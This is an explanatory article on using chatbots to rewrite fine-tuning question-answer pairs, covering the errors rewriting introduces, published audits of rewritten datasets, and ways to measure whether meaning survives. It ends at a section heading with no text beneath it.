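# Using a chatbot to rewrite question-answer pairs for training: quality risks and the case for human checking

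## How a chatbot rewrites training answers, and what can go wrong

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model further on instruction-answer pairs, which are example prompts matched with the answers the model should learn to give. Developers use it to turn a general model into a narrower one, such as a support assistant for one shop or a tutor for one subject. A company that wants a few thousand pairs often already has the raw material in old support emails or forum threads, but people wrote those answers in a hurry, and they are terse, misspelled and uneven in tone. So before training, many developers give every pair to a general chatbot and ask it to tidy up the answer.

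The process involves two models. The rewriter is the chatbot that edits the pairs, taking each source answer and returning a rewritten one. The trained model is the one that developers later fine-tune on the rewritten answers, not the source answers.

### What the trained model learns from an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the tokens of the target answer become more probable. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the negative log-likelihood of the completion, where the completion is the answer half of the pair. For a question x and a target answer of T tokens, that is

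$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where y_t is the t-th token of the answer. (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same sum with a weight on each token; with every weight set to 1 it reduces to this one.) A token that the model already expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the target answer is surprising.

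This sum does not distinguish style from substance. Training raises the probability of the tokens in "Dear customer" in the same way as those in "30 days". The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so the model learns the length of the answers along with their wording, tone and claims.

The trained model also learns to leave out what the rewriter left out. At each position, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If the target has a full stop after "30 days", training raises the probability of the full stop and so lowers the probability of ", unless".

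When a rewriter triples the length of an answer, the training loss sums three times as many terms, and a wrong number still accounts for only one or two of them. A model can therefore reach a low training loss on answers that contain factual errors. One pair changes a model very little, so an isolated error may have no lasting effect. But a rewriter often repeats its errors across many pairs, because it gets the same instructions with each one.

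### Rewriting compared with generating

Much of the literature on machine-made training data is about writing new answers rather than rewriting existing ones. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) describes a distillation approach in which a teacher model answers a given set of instructions from scratch. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) generate both the questions and the answers. They took about 18 million templates from real user queries, matched them to web documents and produced billions of pairs. Commercial services also generate whole pairs, on a small scale. The one described in Alibaba Cloud's *Data cleansing and augmentation* shows a chatbot a few of a customer's pairs and requests a new pair in the same format.

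A rewritten answer is easier to check than a generated one because a checker can compare it with the source answer. Even a reader with no expertise can often see that something is missing. A generated answer has no earlier version, so a checker can only ask whether it is true and whether it answers the question. Checkers can compare a rewritten answer with its source only if somebody keeps the source answers.

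### The usual edits, from safest to riskiest

*Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system for rewriting phone messages and sorts the work into five tasks: formalize, paraphrase, shorten, elaborate and proofread. For training answers, it makes sense to rank edits by how much new content the rewriter has to supply.

When a chatbot corrects spelling and grammar, it adds almost nothing new, but it still has to guess what the writer meant. For example, a misspelled drug name can resemble two real ones.

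The next kind of rewrite changes the layout, turning paragraphs into bullet points, instructions into numbered steps, or answers into a fixed template for each type of task, as in the ReAlign pipeline. This can keep every content word but lose the logic connecting them. "Restart the router, and if the light stays red, reset it" easily turns into a list whose second item is "Reset the router," without the condition.

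Rewriting an answer to make it more formal, polite or warm can remove its hedges. Informal writers express uncertainty with words and phrases like "usually" or "should be ok", which a chatbot may cut because they look unprofessional.

The rewriter can also expand an answer by adding explanation or detail. The default prompt in Data-Juicer's *data_juicer.ops.mapper.optimize_response_mapper module*, part of an open-source toolkit for preparing training data, is a request in Chinese to make the answer more detailed and specific while still answering the original question. The rewriter gets only the question-answer pair, so any extra detail must come from what it absorbed in its own training or from guesswork. Another Data-Juicer tool, documented in *data_juicer.ops.mapper.calibrate_qa_mapper module*, also includes a reference text in the prompt, which the rewriter can draw on for new detail.

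Rewriting the question is among the riskier changes, because the question and answer must still match afterwards. Data-Juicer's *optimize_query_mapper* makes the question more specific and leaves the answer unchanged. According to the documentation, the old answer should still fit the new question, but the tool relies on the chatbot to ensure this. Another tool, in Data-Juicer's *data_juicer.ops.mapper.optimize_qa_mapper module*, rewrites both the question and the answer, so there is no unchanged half to check the other against.

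A little evidence supports ranking edits this way. Zhu and colleagues divided the number of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens by the length of the source text, and inspected the results by hand. They found that ratios above 0.2 often came from hallucination, meaning content that the model had made up. That number is no use as a cut-off for training answers, because the study used short phone messages and 2023 models, and any rewrite meant to expand an answer will exceed 0.2. Still, a higher ratio seems to indicate a higher risk of hallucination.

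### A typical prompt and a batch run

An invented but ordinary prompt for a shop's support archive might read:

> Below are a customer's question and an answer from our records. Rewrite the answer in a courteous, professional tone. Fix spelling and grammar, and make the answer clear and complete. Return only the rewritten answer.

The developer never says what has to stay the same. A chatbot asked to make an answer "complete" and "clear" may add things, and it can easily judge an answer with two conditions to be unclear. Some published prompts are stricter. *How2Everything* (2026), which extracts step-by-step procedures from the web, uses a rewriting prompt that allows only the changes its listed conditions require.

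With a prompt in hand, the run itself is a short program:

1. Load the pairs and, if the developer is careful, set aside a copy.
2. Insert each pair into the prompt and send it to the rewriter, one pair per request.
3. Cut the new text out of the reply. Data-Juicer's tool for rewriting both halves does this with a search pattern that looks for the headings "question" and "answer".
4. If the call fails or the pattern finds nothing, try again. The default in Data-Juicer is three tries.
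5. Filter out bad pairs, often with a model judge, which is a language model that grades or filters answers.
6. Save what remains as the new training set.

The retries deal with failed calls and malformed replies. A fluent reply that contains a false claim has the right format, so it doesn't trigger a retry, and only the filter or a person could catch the error.

*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes a large run of this kind. The researchers extracted 945,683 question-answer pairs from university textbooks and removed duplicates, which left 767,893. The model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote each question and answer together, with the relevant textbook passage in the prompt. It was instructed to check the answer against the passage, replace it if it was wrong, and add any missing reasoning. Afterwards, some questions still referred to outside material, and some answers still had contradictory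 reasoning or missing information. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, filtered these out, removing about 39,000 pairs, or 5%.

That 5% is not the rewriter's error rate. Some of the faults were there before the rewriting. More importantly, the filter checks only for internal contradictions, references to absent material, and missing or irrelevant answers, and the judge gets the finished question and answer without the textbook passage or the source answer. An answer that is wrong throughout but consistent therefore meets every criterion.

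### Two invented examples

Suppose a customer once asked whether shoes can go back after a month, and a shop assistant typed: "usually no after 30 days, but yes if they're faulty, ask the shop". Suppose also that this is the shop's real policy. With the prompt above, the rewriter might return:

> Thank you for your question. Unfortunately, we are unable to accept returns more than 30 days after purchase. We appreciate your understanding.

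The rewritten answer has better grammar and the tone the developer wanted, but it omits the exception for faulty shoes and the advice to ask the shop, and it changes "usually" to a flat refusal. This is an introduced error, a mistake in the rewritten answer that was not in the source answer. A model trained on enough answers like this will turn away a customer whose soles fell off on day 31. Someone who reads only the rewritten answer has no reason to suspect a mistake.

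For the second example, take the question "What is 17 × 6?" with the source answer "112". The right answer is 102. A rewriter with instructions to add an explanation might return:

> Split 17 into 10 and 7.
> 1. 10 × 6 = 60
> 2. 7 × 6 = 52
> 3. 60 + 52 = 112
>
> The answer is 112.

The total of 112 is an inherited error, a mistake in the source answer that survives rewriting. It now looks much more trustworthy than the bare "112" did. Correct steps lead to 102, so any steps that end at 112 must include at least one false step. Here the rewriter added 7 × 6 = 52, an introduced error that makes the steps reach the inherited total.

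A current chatbot would very likely catch the error in this sum. The example stands in for mistakes that a rewriter can't recognize, such as a wrong warranty period that only the company could correct, and for prompts that tell it to work towards the answer it has. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a real example of the second case. The researchers extracted millions of pairs from web pages and had two models reformat them. Where an answer came without an explanation, the models tried to fill in the intermediate steps "leading to the given answer". If the given answer is wrong, this is likely to produce errors like the false multiplication above.

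A rewritten answer is faithful if it has the same meaning as the source answer, even if the source was wrong. It is correct if it is true and answers the question, regardless of the source. The change in meaning made the shoe answer incorrect as well as unfaithful. The sum is incorrect even though its result is faithful to the source. If the rewriter had changed 112 to 102, the answer would have been correct but unfaithful. Fan and colleagues wanted DeepSeek-V3 to make this kind of change whenever the textbook contradicted the answer.

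This makes the developer's prompt hard to write. An instruction to preserve the meaning protects both the shoe policy and the wrong sum. An instruction to fix mistakes might correct the sum, but it also lets the chatbot change a policy that merely looks odd. Supplying a trusted reference text, as Fan and colleagues did, helps, but a shop with a folder of old emails may not have one.

### The kinds of error

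- Added claims are statements with no basis in the source answer. *MAmmoTH-VL*, a project on training data that pairs questions with images, had this problem: a manual inspection for *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) turned up hallucinations in the rewritten data, particularly where the task was to read text in an image or interpret a chart. The rewritten answers also tended to be longer, and so had more room for such claims.

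- Dropped conditions and hedges are what went wrong with the shoes. A style rule can cause the same damage on purpose. The otherwise strict prompt in *How2Everything* includes the line "Rephrase any negative or prohibitive steps into positive actions, or remove them." That makes for a cleaner sequence of steps. It would also be a way to lose "do not mix this with bleach".

- Sometimes the rewriter changes the answer itself. Zhao and colleagues had a model retry maths problems that it had just failed, this time with a teacher's full solution in the prompt and instructions to solve the problem in its own way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 19,254 problems reached this stage, and for 7,634 of them (40%) none of ten attempts counted as correct. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 4,719 of 21,054, or 22%. These are small models on problems that were hard for them, the task is looser than polishing, and the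 researchers suspect that Qwen was simply worse at following instructions. A large chatbot should do far better. Still, a right answer in the prompt is no guarantee of a right answer in the output. Zhao and colleagues could handle this because maths answers are easy to check: they kept a rewrite only if its answer was correct and otherwise used the source solution.

- Question and answer can stop matching, even when each is fine alone. If "Can I return shoes?" becomes "Can I return shoes that I bought online in a sale?", an old answer about shop purchases is now a wrong answer, though nobody has touched a word of it.

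- Traces of the rewriter can end up in the target: an opening such as "Certainly! Here is the rewritten answer", a stock apology, or the name of the company that made the chatbot in an answer to "Who are you?". The default prompt in Data-Juicer for rewriting answers includes a request for the answer alone, with no extra content, so its developers evidently expected trouble of this sort. But the tool then only trims blank space from the ends of the reply, and a stray "Certainly!" would go into the training set.

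- Some faults exist only across the whole set. One answer that begins "Thank you for your question" is harmless, and forty thousand of them are a habit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, list diversity measures for this purpose, among them the number of distinct words as a share of all words. They also discuss model collapse, the gradual loss of skills in models that train repeatedly on machine-made text. A rewriter that receives one pair per request has no way to notice that it has used the same opening all day, and a person who reads one pair at a time may not notice either.

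For added and dropped content there is a neat automatic test. Zhu and colleagues used a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, and ran it in both directions. If the rewritten answer doesn't follow from the source answer, the rewriter has probably added something. If the source answer doesn't follow from the rewritten one, something has probably gone missing. The shoe refusal should fail both ways, since a flat "no" is a stronger claim than "usually no", and a dropped hedge is therefore also an added claim. The wrong total in the sum triggers neither alarm, because 112 is in both texts. (The made-up steps might trigger the first, but so would true ones.)

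### What human checking can mean

"A person checked the data" can describe at least three different jobs.

One check, for faithfulness, is to read the rewritten answer beside its source answer and look for differences in meaning. This takes patience and ordinary literacy, and it would catch the shoe refusal in seconds. It would not catch the total of 112, because the source answer has the same total. The check also works only if the developer kept the source answers. The dataset card in *WebInstructSub bucket*, which covers part of the data that Yue and colleagues collected, lists the original question and answer in separate fields from the refined ones, so anyone can compare them. Alibaba Cloud likewise saves processed data as a new version without overwriting the old one.

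Another job is to check that the answer is correct, for example by doing the sum, looking up the returns policy or asking a pharmacist. This catches errors that were in the original answer as well as those the rewrite introduced. It is slower, and in a specialist field it requires a specialist. Alibaba Cloud, whose service masks, filters and generates training data, recommends that customers check the cleaned set for integrity and authenticity. It tells them to skip the processing for some material, including legal documents, medical records and technical manuals.

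Some people check a rewritten answer by reading only that answer and seeing whether it sounds right. This is a weak check because it mostly measures the quality that the rewriter was meant to improve. *MAmmoTH-VL* considers human review ideal but too costly at scale, so it had the same model that rewrote the data judge the result, on the assumption that the model verifies better than it writes.

A developer who finds an error can delete the pair, go back to the source answer, or have a person write a better one. The human-written answer then becomes a training target and can contain mistakes of its own. If the same error keeps appearing, it makes sense to change the prompt and rerun the whole batch, but this replaces every answer, including those someone had already read and approved.

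## What expert audits and dataset papers report

The most direct way to learn how often rewriting damages an answer is to have subject experts compare a random sample of rewritten pairs with their source answers. Very few researchers have published such a count. The one large expert audit is from 2023, but it covers answers that a chatbot wrote from scratch. Most of the other evidence comes from papers that introduce new datasets, which often describe the human check in a single paragraph.

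### The CoachLM audit

Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 instruction-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 generated, and many researchers have trained models on it. For *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) at Huawei recruited 17 language experts to go through a random sample of 6,000 Alpaca pairs. The experts had on average eleven years' experience in work such as translation, editing and technical writing, and none was an author of the study.

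They first set aside 1,088 pairs. In 42% of these, a key part of the question was unusable, as when a question asked for a title for an article but the pair contained only a placeholder for the text. Another 28% required too much specialist knowledge, and 16% raised safety or copyright problems. The rest involved images, video or sound, or poems and lyrics that would have taken too long to rewrite.

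The experts revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 pairs (46.8%). The job took 129 person-days, including the initial sorting and quality control.

It would be a mistake to read 46.8% as an error rate. The experts scored questions and answers out of 100 on nine criteria. An unsafe answer could get at most 40, and an answer with a flaw in correctness, relevance, completeness or readability at most 80. The last 20 points were for richness and warmth. Experts had to keep revising a faulty pair until it scored at least 95, so an answer that was true and complete but plain could also end up among the 2,301. Liu and colleagues sorted the revised answers by the main change that each one received:

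| Main change to the answer | Share of 2,301 |
|---|---|
| Added explanation, background, reasoning or further angles | 43.7% |
| Rewrote for fluency, relevance or logic | 24.5% |
| Adjusted layout or tone | 23.3% |
| Corrected factual, arithmetical or common-sense mistakes | 6.7% |
| Other changes, including safety | 1.9% |

The 6.7% comes to about 154 answers, or 3% of the pairs the experts examined. The true share of false answers was probably higher. Each answer has only one label, so an answer with a wrong date and a thin explanation may be counted in the first row. The experts had also set aside about 300 pairs as too specialised, and a language expert would find false claims hardest to spot in those.

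A much smaller check gave a much worse result. *Self-Instruct* (2023) introduced the method behind Alpaca, in which a model invents new tasks from a few examples and then answers them. One of the paper's authors read 200 random examples that GPT-3 had written. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%. GPT-3 was an older model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which explains some of the gap between the two studies. They also classified errors differently, since an irrelevant output failed the *Self-Instruct* check, whereas the CoachLM table groups irrelevance with clumsy prose. Even if every answer in that group counts as wrong, the CoachLM figure rises only to about 15%.

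Both audits covered machine-generated answers that had not been rewritten, so they are evidence about source answers. A developer who polishes a machine-made set from that period starts with many faults, and some will survive as inherited errors. The second half of the CoachLM study is more useful for judging how many new errors a rewriter adds.

### A rewriter trained on the experts' edits

Liu and colleagues used the experts' edits to train a rewriter, CoachLM. In each training example, the input was an original pair with an instruction to improve it, and the target was the expert's version. For the main experiment, they used only the 30% of edits with the largest edit distance, about 700 pairs. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. They started from ChatGLM2, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside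 a model).

A model trained on the heaviest edits will probably edit heavily, as CoachLM did. When it rewrote the Alpaca dataset, the average answer grew from 44 words to 143, though it changed only about 8,000 of the questions. About 1.3% of its outputs were not valid question-answer pairs, so the researchers restored the originals. That figure doesn't count fluent outputs that contain false claims.

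According to the study's abstract, the share of "high-quality" pairs rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. ChatGPT did the rating, scoring each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, and anything above 4.5 counted as high-quality. The average score rose only from 3.95 to 4.31, so much of the increase in high-quality pairs comes from a modest shift in scores that moved many answers above 4.5.

Three other language experts scored 150 random pairs before and after rewriting, without knowing which version was which. Their average score for the answers rose from 71.2 to 75.0 out of 100. All three saw a small improvement, but the new average was still below 80, the highest score allowed for an answer with a basic flaw.

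One evaluator also described a case in which CoachLM treated hallucinated content as fact and expanded on it. Liu and colleagues do not say how often this happened. It is the same kind of failure as the invented sum earlier, where the rewriter supplied steps that led to 112. Another evaluator found the rewritten answers too detailed for simple questions, such as the sum of two numbers.

Training on the rewritten pairs improved the model. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA once on the original Alpaca set and once on the rewritten one, then compared each version's answers with reference answers to 150 test tasks. With the model PandaLM as judge, the win rate was 48.0% for the version trained on the original set and 67.7% for the one trained on the rewritten set, counting a tie as half a win. On three other test sets, the win rate rose by between 8 and 22 percentage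 points. The human experts again found an improvement, but a smaller one. Their average score for the 150 test answers rose from 58.6 to 64.3 out of 100.

It is less clear that the experts' edits deserve the credit. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained three versions of the rewriter on all the expert edits, each starting from a different model. The version built on ChatGLM2 led to a win rate of 56.7%. The version built on LLaMA led to 49.3%, barely above the 48.0% for no rewriting at all. The edits were the same, so most of the benefit seems to have come from what ChatGLM2 could already do. That makes the study more relevant to current practice, in which developers use a general chatbot and no expert edits. (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Web-Crawled Data for High-Quality Fine-Tuning*, also did without expert edits. They trained a converter on messy web pairs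 that they had automatically matched with cleaner ones, and reported a 9.4% average gain on Chinese maths problems over training on the clean data alone.)

The experts' revisions also helped, and the gain grew in proportion to the number of revised pairs. Merging the 2,301 revised pairs into the otherwise unchanged Alpaca set raised the win rate from 48.0% to 52.0%. Liu and colleagues estimated from the trend that about 7,300 human-revised pairs would improve the trained model more than machine-rewriting the whole set. That is well beyond the range of their data, so the exact number is unreliable.

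Huawei later used CoachLM in its own data pipeline but kept the human annotators. CoachLM rewrote the pairs first, and the annotators then cleaned and revised the rewrites to the same acceptance standard as before. In a batch of about 40,000 pairs, productivity rose from around 80 finished pairs per person-day to nearly 100. The researchers put the net gain at 15–20% after allowing for the annotators' growing experience.

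### Polished sets that nobody read

Later dataset papers use far better rewriters, and many of them describe less human reading. A survey of legal AI, *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that general chatbots such as ChatGPT had produced most of the fine-tuning data for legal models, with consultation websites among the sources. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view of machine-made data in general: most researchers test only the trained model, and those who examine the data itself lean heavily on model judges. (Developers who train on a chatbot's output also need to read its terms of use, because major providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of outputs to build competing models.)

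In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) built a customer-service dataset close to the shop example in the previous section. They started with a public collection of synthetic bank conversations and asked GPT-4.1 to make the agents' answers clearer, more natural and suitable in length, which produced 183,337 examples. GPT-4.1 received the client's question, a summary of the conversation so far and the original answer. A pattern-matching program then removed formatting noise, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged offensive text. Neither tool would detect a wrong fee or a missing deadline.

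The paper does not report that anyone read the refined answers. Three evaluators did score the trained models' replies, 500 from each of eight models, or 4,000 in all. Putting a tenth of that effort into checking the training answers would have given the researchers an error rate for their data.

GPT-4.1 also refined the answers in the test set, which served as the reference for the automatic scores. If it made the same mistake in both the training and test sets, a model trained on the data would score well for repeating it. Imitating the references does seem to raise a model's score. The best small models matched the wording of the references more closely than GPT-4.1 did when it answered the same questions, yet human evaluators gave GPT-4.1 4.63 out of 5 and gave 4.15 to the best of the small models they rated.

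An automatic filter can even favour damaged answers. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash rephrased answers drawn from Wikipedia articles until the researchers had 10,000 pairs. They kept a rephrased answer if it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which gives higher scores to short sentences and short words, and dropped the pair after three failures. Cutting a condition shortens a sentence, which tends to raise its score. For example, the rule "no returns after 30 days, unless the shoes are faulty" is easier to read without its second half. The researchers wanted to change only the style, but this filter doesn't check whether the content stayed the same.

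Shortening answers carries the same risk, even without a filter. In *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs* (2025), the researchers rephrased and summarised the answers in an existing dataset to suit small models and limited computing power. The answers were about smart home security, where a missing step could leave a door lock or camera open to intruders.

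### When readers like a rewrite that has changed the content

Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, used GPT-5-nano to make comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis seek peer support, warmer and more supportive. They then trained a smaller model to make the same kind of revision. The prompt called for a natural Reddit tone and ruled out emojis, overly clinical language and crisis hotline recommendations. The last rule may suit a peer forum, but a model that follows it strictly could delete a hotline number that the original commenter included.

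The researchers checked 2,000 rewritten comments with automatic measures of similarity and contradiction. Similarity was high and contradiction low, so they concluded that the rewriting mainly strengthened the comments without changing much of their content. In a separate test, crowd workers compared GPT-5-nano's rewrites with the originals and preferred the rewrite in 182 of 213 comparisons (85.4%). They were much less sure that the rewrites kept to the original content. Their average rating on that question was 3.10 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), close to the neutral midpoint of 3.

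These results are compatible. The rewrites averaged 103 words and the originals 33, about the same tripling as in CoachLM. New advice on the same subject does not contradict the original and leaves the text broadly similar, so measures of this kind can easily fail to detect it, while a person sees at once that the comment contains more than its writer put there. The crowd workers did not count individual changes, but annotators for *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) did, and confirmed 139 lost facts and 219 added ones in doctors' replies that a model had edited for empathy.

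Preference ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a faithfulness check. A developer who asked the crowd workers only which version they liked would have seen an 85.4% preference for the rewrites and used them.

### What a high average can hide

In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model to imitate how individual people think and write. They collected posts, blogs and product reviews, then used Llama 3.3 70B to clean the texts and replace private details with fictitious ones. The same model then wrote user profiles, scenes and question-answer pairs based on the texts. Some profiles described experiences the user had never had, so the researchers had a second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, score everything. This filter removed about 40% of the question-answer pairs. The final training set had about 1.2 million examples.

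People checked the data only after that. Three graduate students, none of them co-authors, assessed 120 examples from the training set. Two students rated each example from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no hallucination and high plausibility. The average rating was 4.65. Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, that is slightly too low even for tentative conclusions.

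Very different datasets could produce an average rating of 4.65. If 35% of the ratings were 4 and the rest 5, the set would have many small blemishes and no serious faults. If 9% were 1 and the rest 5, about one example in eleven would be badly wrong. A developer would use the first set as it stood and send the second back for repair. The students' ratings could have been used to count the examples below some threshold, which would have distinguished between these cases.

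*VEILED-SH* (2026) gives failure rates, although for rewritten questions in a test set, not for training answers. Three models rewrote posts from self-harm forums as messages to a counsellor, a search box or a triage service. Two of the study's authors compared 270 rewrites with their source posts, without knowing which model had written which. An estimated 10.1% of rewrites (interval 6.3% to 14.4%) failed on severity, meaning how serious the situation appears. Plain rewrites should do better, because these models also had to adopt a persona and a setting. Even so, the study is from 2026, and its rewrites had already been through an automatic quality evaluation.

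The two authors often disagreed with each other, too. On the 90 rewrites that both read, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.315 for severity and slightly below zero for whether the style suited the setting. So the 10.1% depends a good deal on who was reading, and style scores from a single reader may mean very little.

### Reading every pair

Some teams had people read everything. For *DiaCBT* (2025), a set of counselling dialogues, reviewers screened all 3,600 model-generated segments and kept 2,613, or 73%. For *CoralVQA* (2025), a set of questions about photographs of coral reefs, twelve students with a background in marine science corrected the pairs that GPT-4o had generated, and a second annotator checked each pair again. Experts then inspected a random 10% of each annotator's work, and any portion less than 95% accurate went back for another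 full check. Both teams were checking generated material, so their rejection rates do not apply to rewritten answers, but the *CoralVQA* procedure would work just as well for rewritten answers.

In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 43,000 Chinese legal consultations. They report that licensed legal professionals reviewed all the responses, but they don't say how many errors the reviewers found. Huawei's experts examined about 47 pairs per person-day, and at that pace reviewing this set would take over 900 person-days. The legal reviewers may have worked faster, since Huawei's experts were also rewriting. Without an error count, it is hard to tell how closely they read the responses.

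The same paper shows why lawyers need to check legal answers. To get bad examples to train against, the researchers had a language model write fluent, professional answers with deliberate but subtle flaws, such as a wrong statute or a conclusion with no legal support. A reader who judges answers by their polish would be unlikely to notice these flaws. Lu and colleagues also found many flawed answers in LawBench, a widely used legal test, including wrong conclusions and misread statutes. To correct them, they had a model flag suspect answers and suggest revisions, which lawyers then reviewed line by line. Lawyers may never have seen the errors that the model failed to flag.

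Letting a model decide what people read saves time, and teams do this in different ways. In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), a model judge sorted mental-health advice by its average score. Two licensed clinical psychologists reviewed the answers that scored 4 or more, trained annotators edited those between 2.5 and 4, and a model rewrote the rest. Having psychologists review the answers the judge scored highest was sensible, because a confident mistake is most likely to be missed there. However, the edited answers went back to the model judge and entered the dataset only if it accepted them, so the judge could reject a human correction.

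*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical test HealthBench, tests this kind of sorting directly. A model estimated how much work each translated case still needed, and physicians then made their own assessments. The model agreed with the first physician on 48 of 79 conversations and 33 of 79 grading guides. Two physicians agreed with each other on 48 of 80 and 43 of 80. On conversations, the model did about as well as a second physician, but neither reliably predicted what the first would want changed. The team gave up on sorting, and physicians reviewed every case in full.

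Human review can also guide a model's review. For *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (2025), people read 200 of 51,800 generated pairs, and the researchers turned the failures they found into a scoring guide, which GPT-4.1 then applied to the rest of the set. This makes good use of a small amount of expert time, but the guide will miss any fault too rare to appear among the 200 pairs.

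The checks side by side, with rewriting projects first:

| Source | What the model did | Pairs | Read by people | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CoachLM rewrote Alpaca | about 52,000 | 150 | three language experts | 71.2 before, 75.0 after, out of 100 |
| Cooray and colleagues | GPT-4.1 refined bank agents' answers | 183,337 | none reported | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5-nano rewrote forum comments | – | 213 comparisons in a separate test | crowd workers | 85.4% preferred; content match 3.10 of 5 |
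| *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* | Gemini 2.0 Flash rephrased answers | 10,000 | – | – | selection by reading-ease score |
| *VEILED-SH* | three models rewrote questions | – | 270 | two authors | 10.1% failed on severity |
| Lei and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B turned posts into training examples | about 1.2 million | 120 | three graduate students | mean 4.65 of 5; agreement 0.65 |
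| Lu and colleagues | a model wrote flawed legal answers for contrast | over 43,000 | all | legal professionals | no error count |
| *Self-Instruct* | GPT-3 generated examples | about 82,000 | 200 | one author | 58% of outputs acceptable |
| *DiaCBT* | a model generated counselling segments | 3,600 | all | – | 73% kept |
| *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* | a model generated pairs | 51,800 | 200 | – | failures became a scoring guide |
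| *CoralVQA* | GPT-4o generated questions on images | – | all, then a 10% sample | twelve students, then experts | rechecks wherever accuracy fell below 95% |

### Why published checks may look too good

None of these projects measured the share of polished answers whose meaning changed, which is the figure a developer with a folder of old support emails would most want. The figures they did produce are probably optimistic.

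Small random samples can reveal common faults but are of little use for finding rare and dangerous ones. If 1% of the examples in the *HumanLLM* training set, or about 12,000, were seriously wrong, a random sample of 120 would still contain none of them about 30% of the time.

Who checks the data also matters. Authors know what the rewriter was supposed to do, so they may read a vague sentence in the intended sense. They also have a paper to publish, which may make them more lenient. *Self-Instruct* and *VEILED-SH* reported unflattering numbers even though their own authors did the checking, so this bias need not be large. Lei and colleagues avoided it by using checkers from outside their team, and Liu and colleagues also hid the source of each answer from their evaluators.

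Unpublished failures are harder to allow for. A researcher who finds that ten of fifty rewritten answers are ruined will normally change the prompt and run the batch again, and only the last version gets into the paper. If the data never becomes good enough, there may be no paper. Companies have even less reason to publish a dataset they discarded. The published checks therefore come mostly from projects in which rewriting worked well enough to continue, and a developer's first attempt with an untested prompt is likely to turn out worse than the published results.

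## Comparisons of texts before and after rewriting: does the meaning survive?

Several research groups have measured how much a chatbot's edits change a text's meaning, which most dataset papers don't examine. They have a chatbot revise a finished text and compare the two versions, without training a model on either. Most of the texts are essays, social media posts or single sentences from scientific and medical writing, so none quite match an archive of support answers. The studies seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure meaning in different ways.

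### Measuring a change in meaning

The cheapest measure is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. To compare a source answer with a rewritten one, a program computes their vectors a and b and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

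The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1.

Cosine similarity can miss a dropped "not", as an example with very crude vectors shows. Each vector has one entry for every word in the language, which is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the source answer is "You should not take this tablet with grapefruit juice or any alcohol", which has twelve different words. If the rewriter drops "not", the other eleven remain, and the similarity is 11/√(12 × 11), or 0.96. A safe rewrite, "Avoid grapefruit juice and alcohol while on this medicine", has nine words and shares four with the source, so its similarity is only 4/√(12 × 9), or 0.38, much lower than that of the dangerous version.

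Real embedding models would give the safe rewrite a much higher score, and they react somewhat to a missing "not". But they still represent the whole text as a single vector, and one short word in a 150-word answer has little influence on it.

Entailment tests, like the two-way check that Zhu and colleagues ran on phone messages, are better suited to this case because the model processes both texts together. "You should take this tablet" contradicts "You should not take this tablet", so a rewrite that changes one to the other should fail the test. Long answers are harder to check because the test gives a single verdict on the whole answer, even when a dozen claims are faithful and one is false.

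A claim-by-claim comparison is slower but more informative. The checker splits the source answer into separate claims (no grapefruit juice, no alcohol), looks for each one in the rewritten answer, and marks it as kept, altered or missing. The checker then compares the claims in the rewritten answer with the source to find additions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, automated a strict version of this comparison for particular kinds of document. Their program for recipes extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. They also tried general-purpose measures on the same documents, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, but these accounted for at most 25% of the variance in the strict scores.

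### Eighty-six student essays

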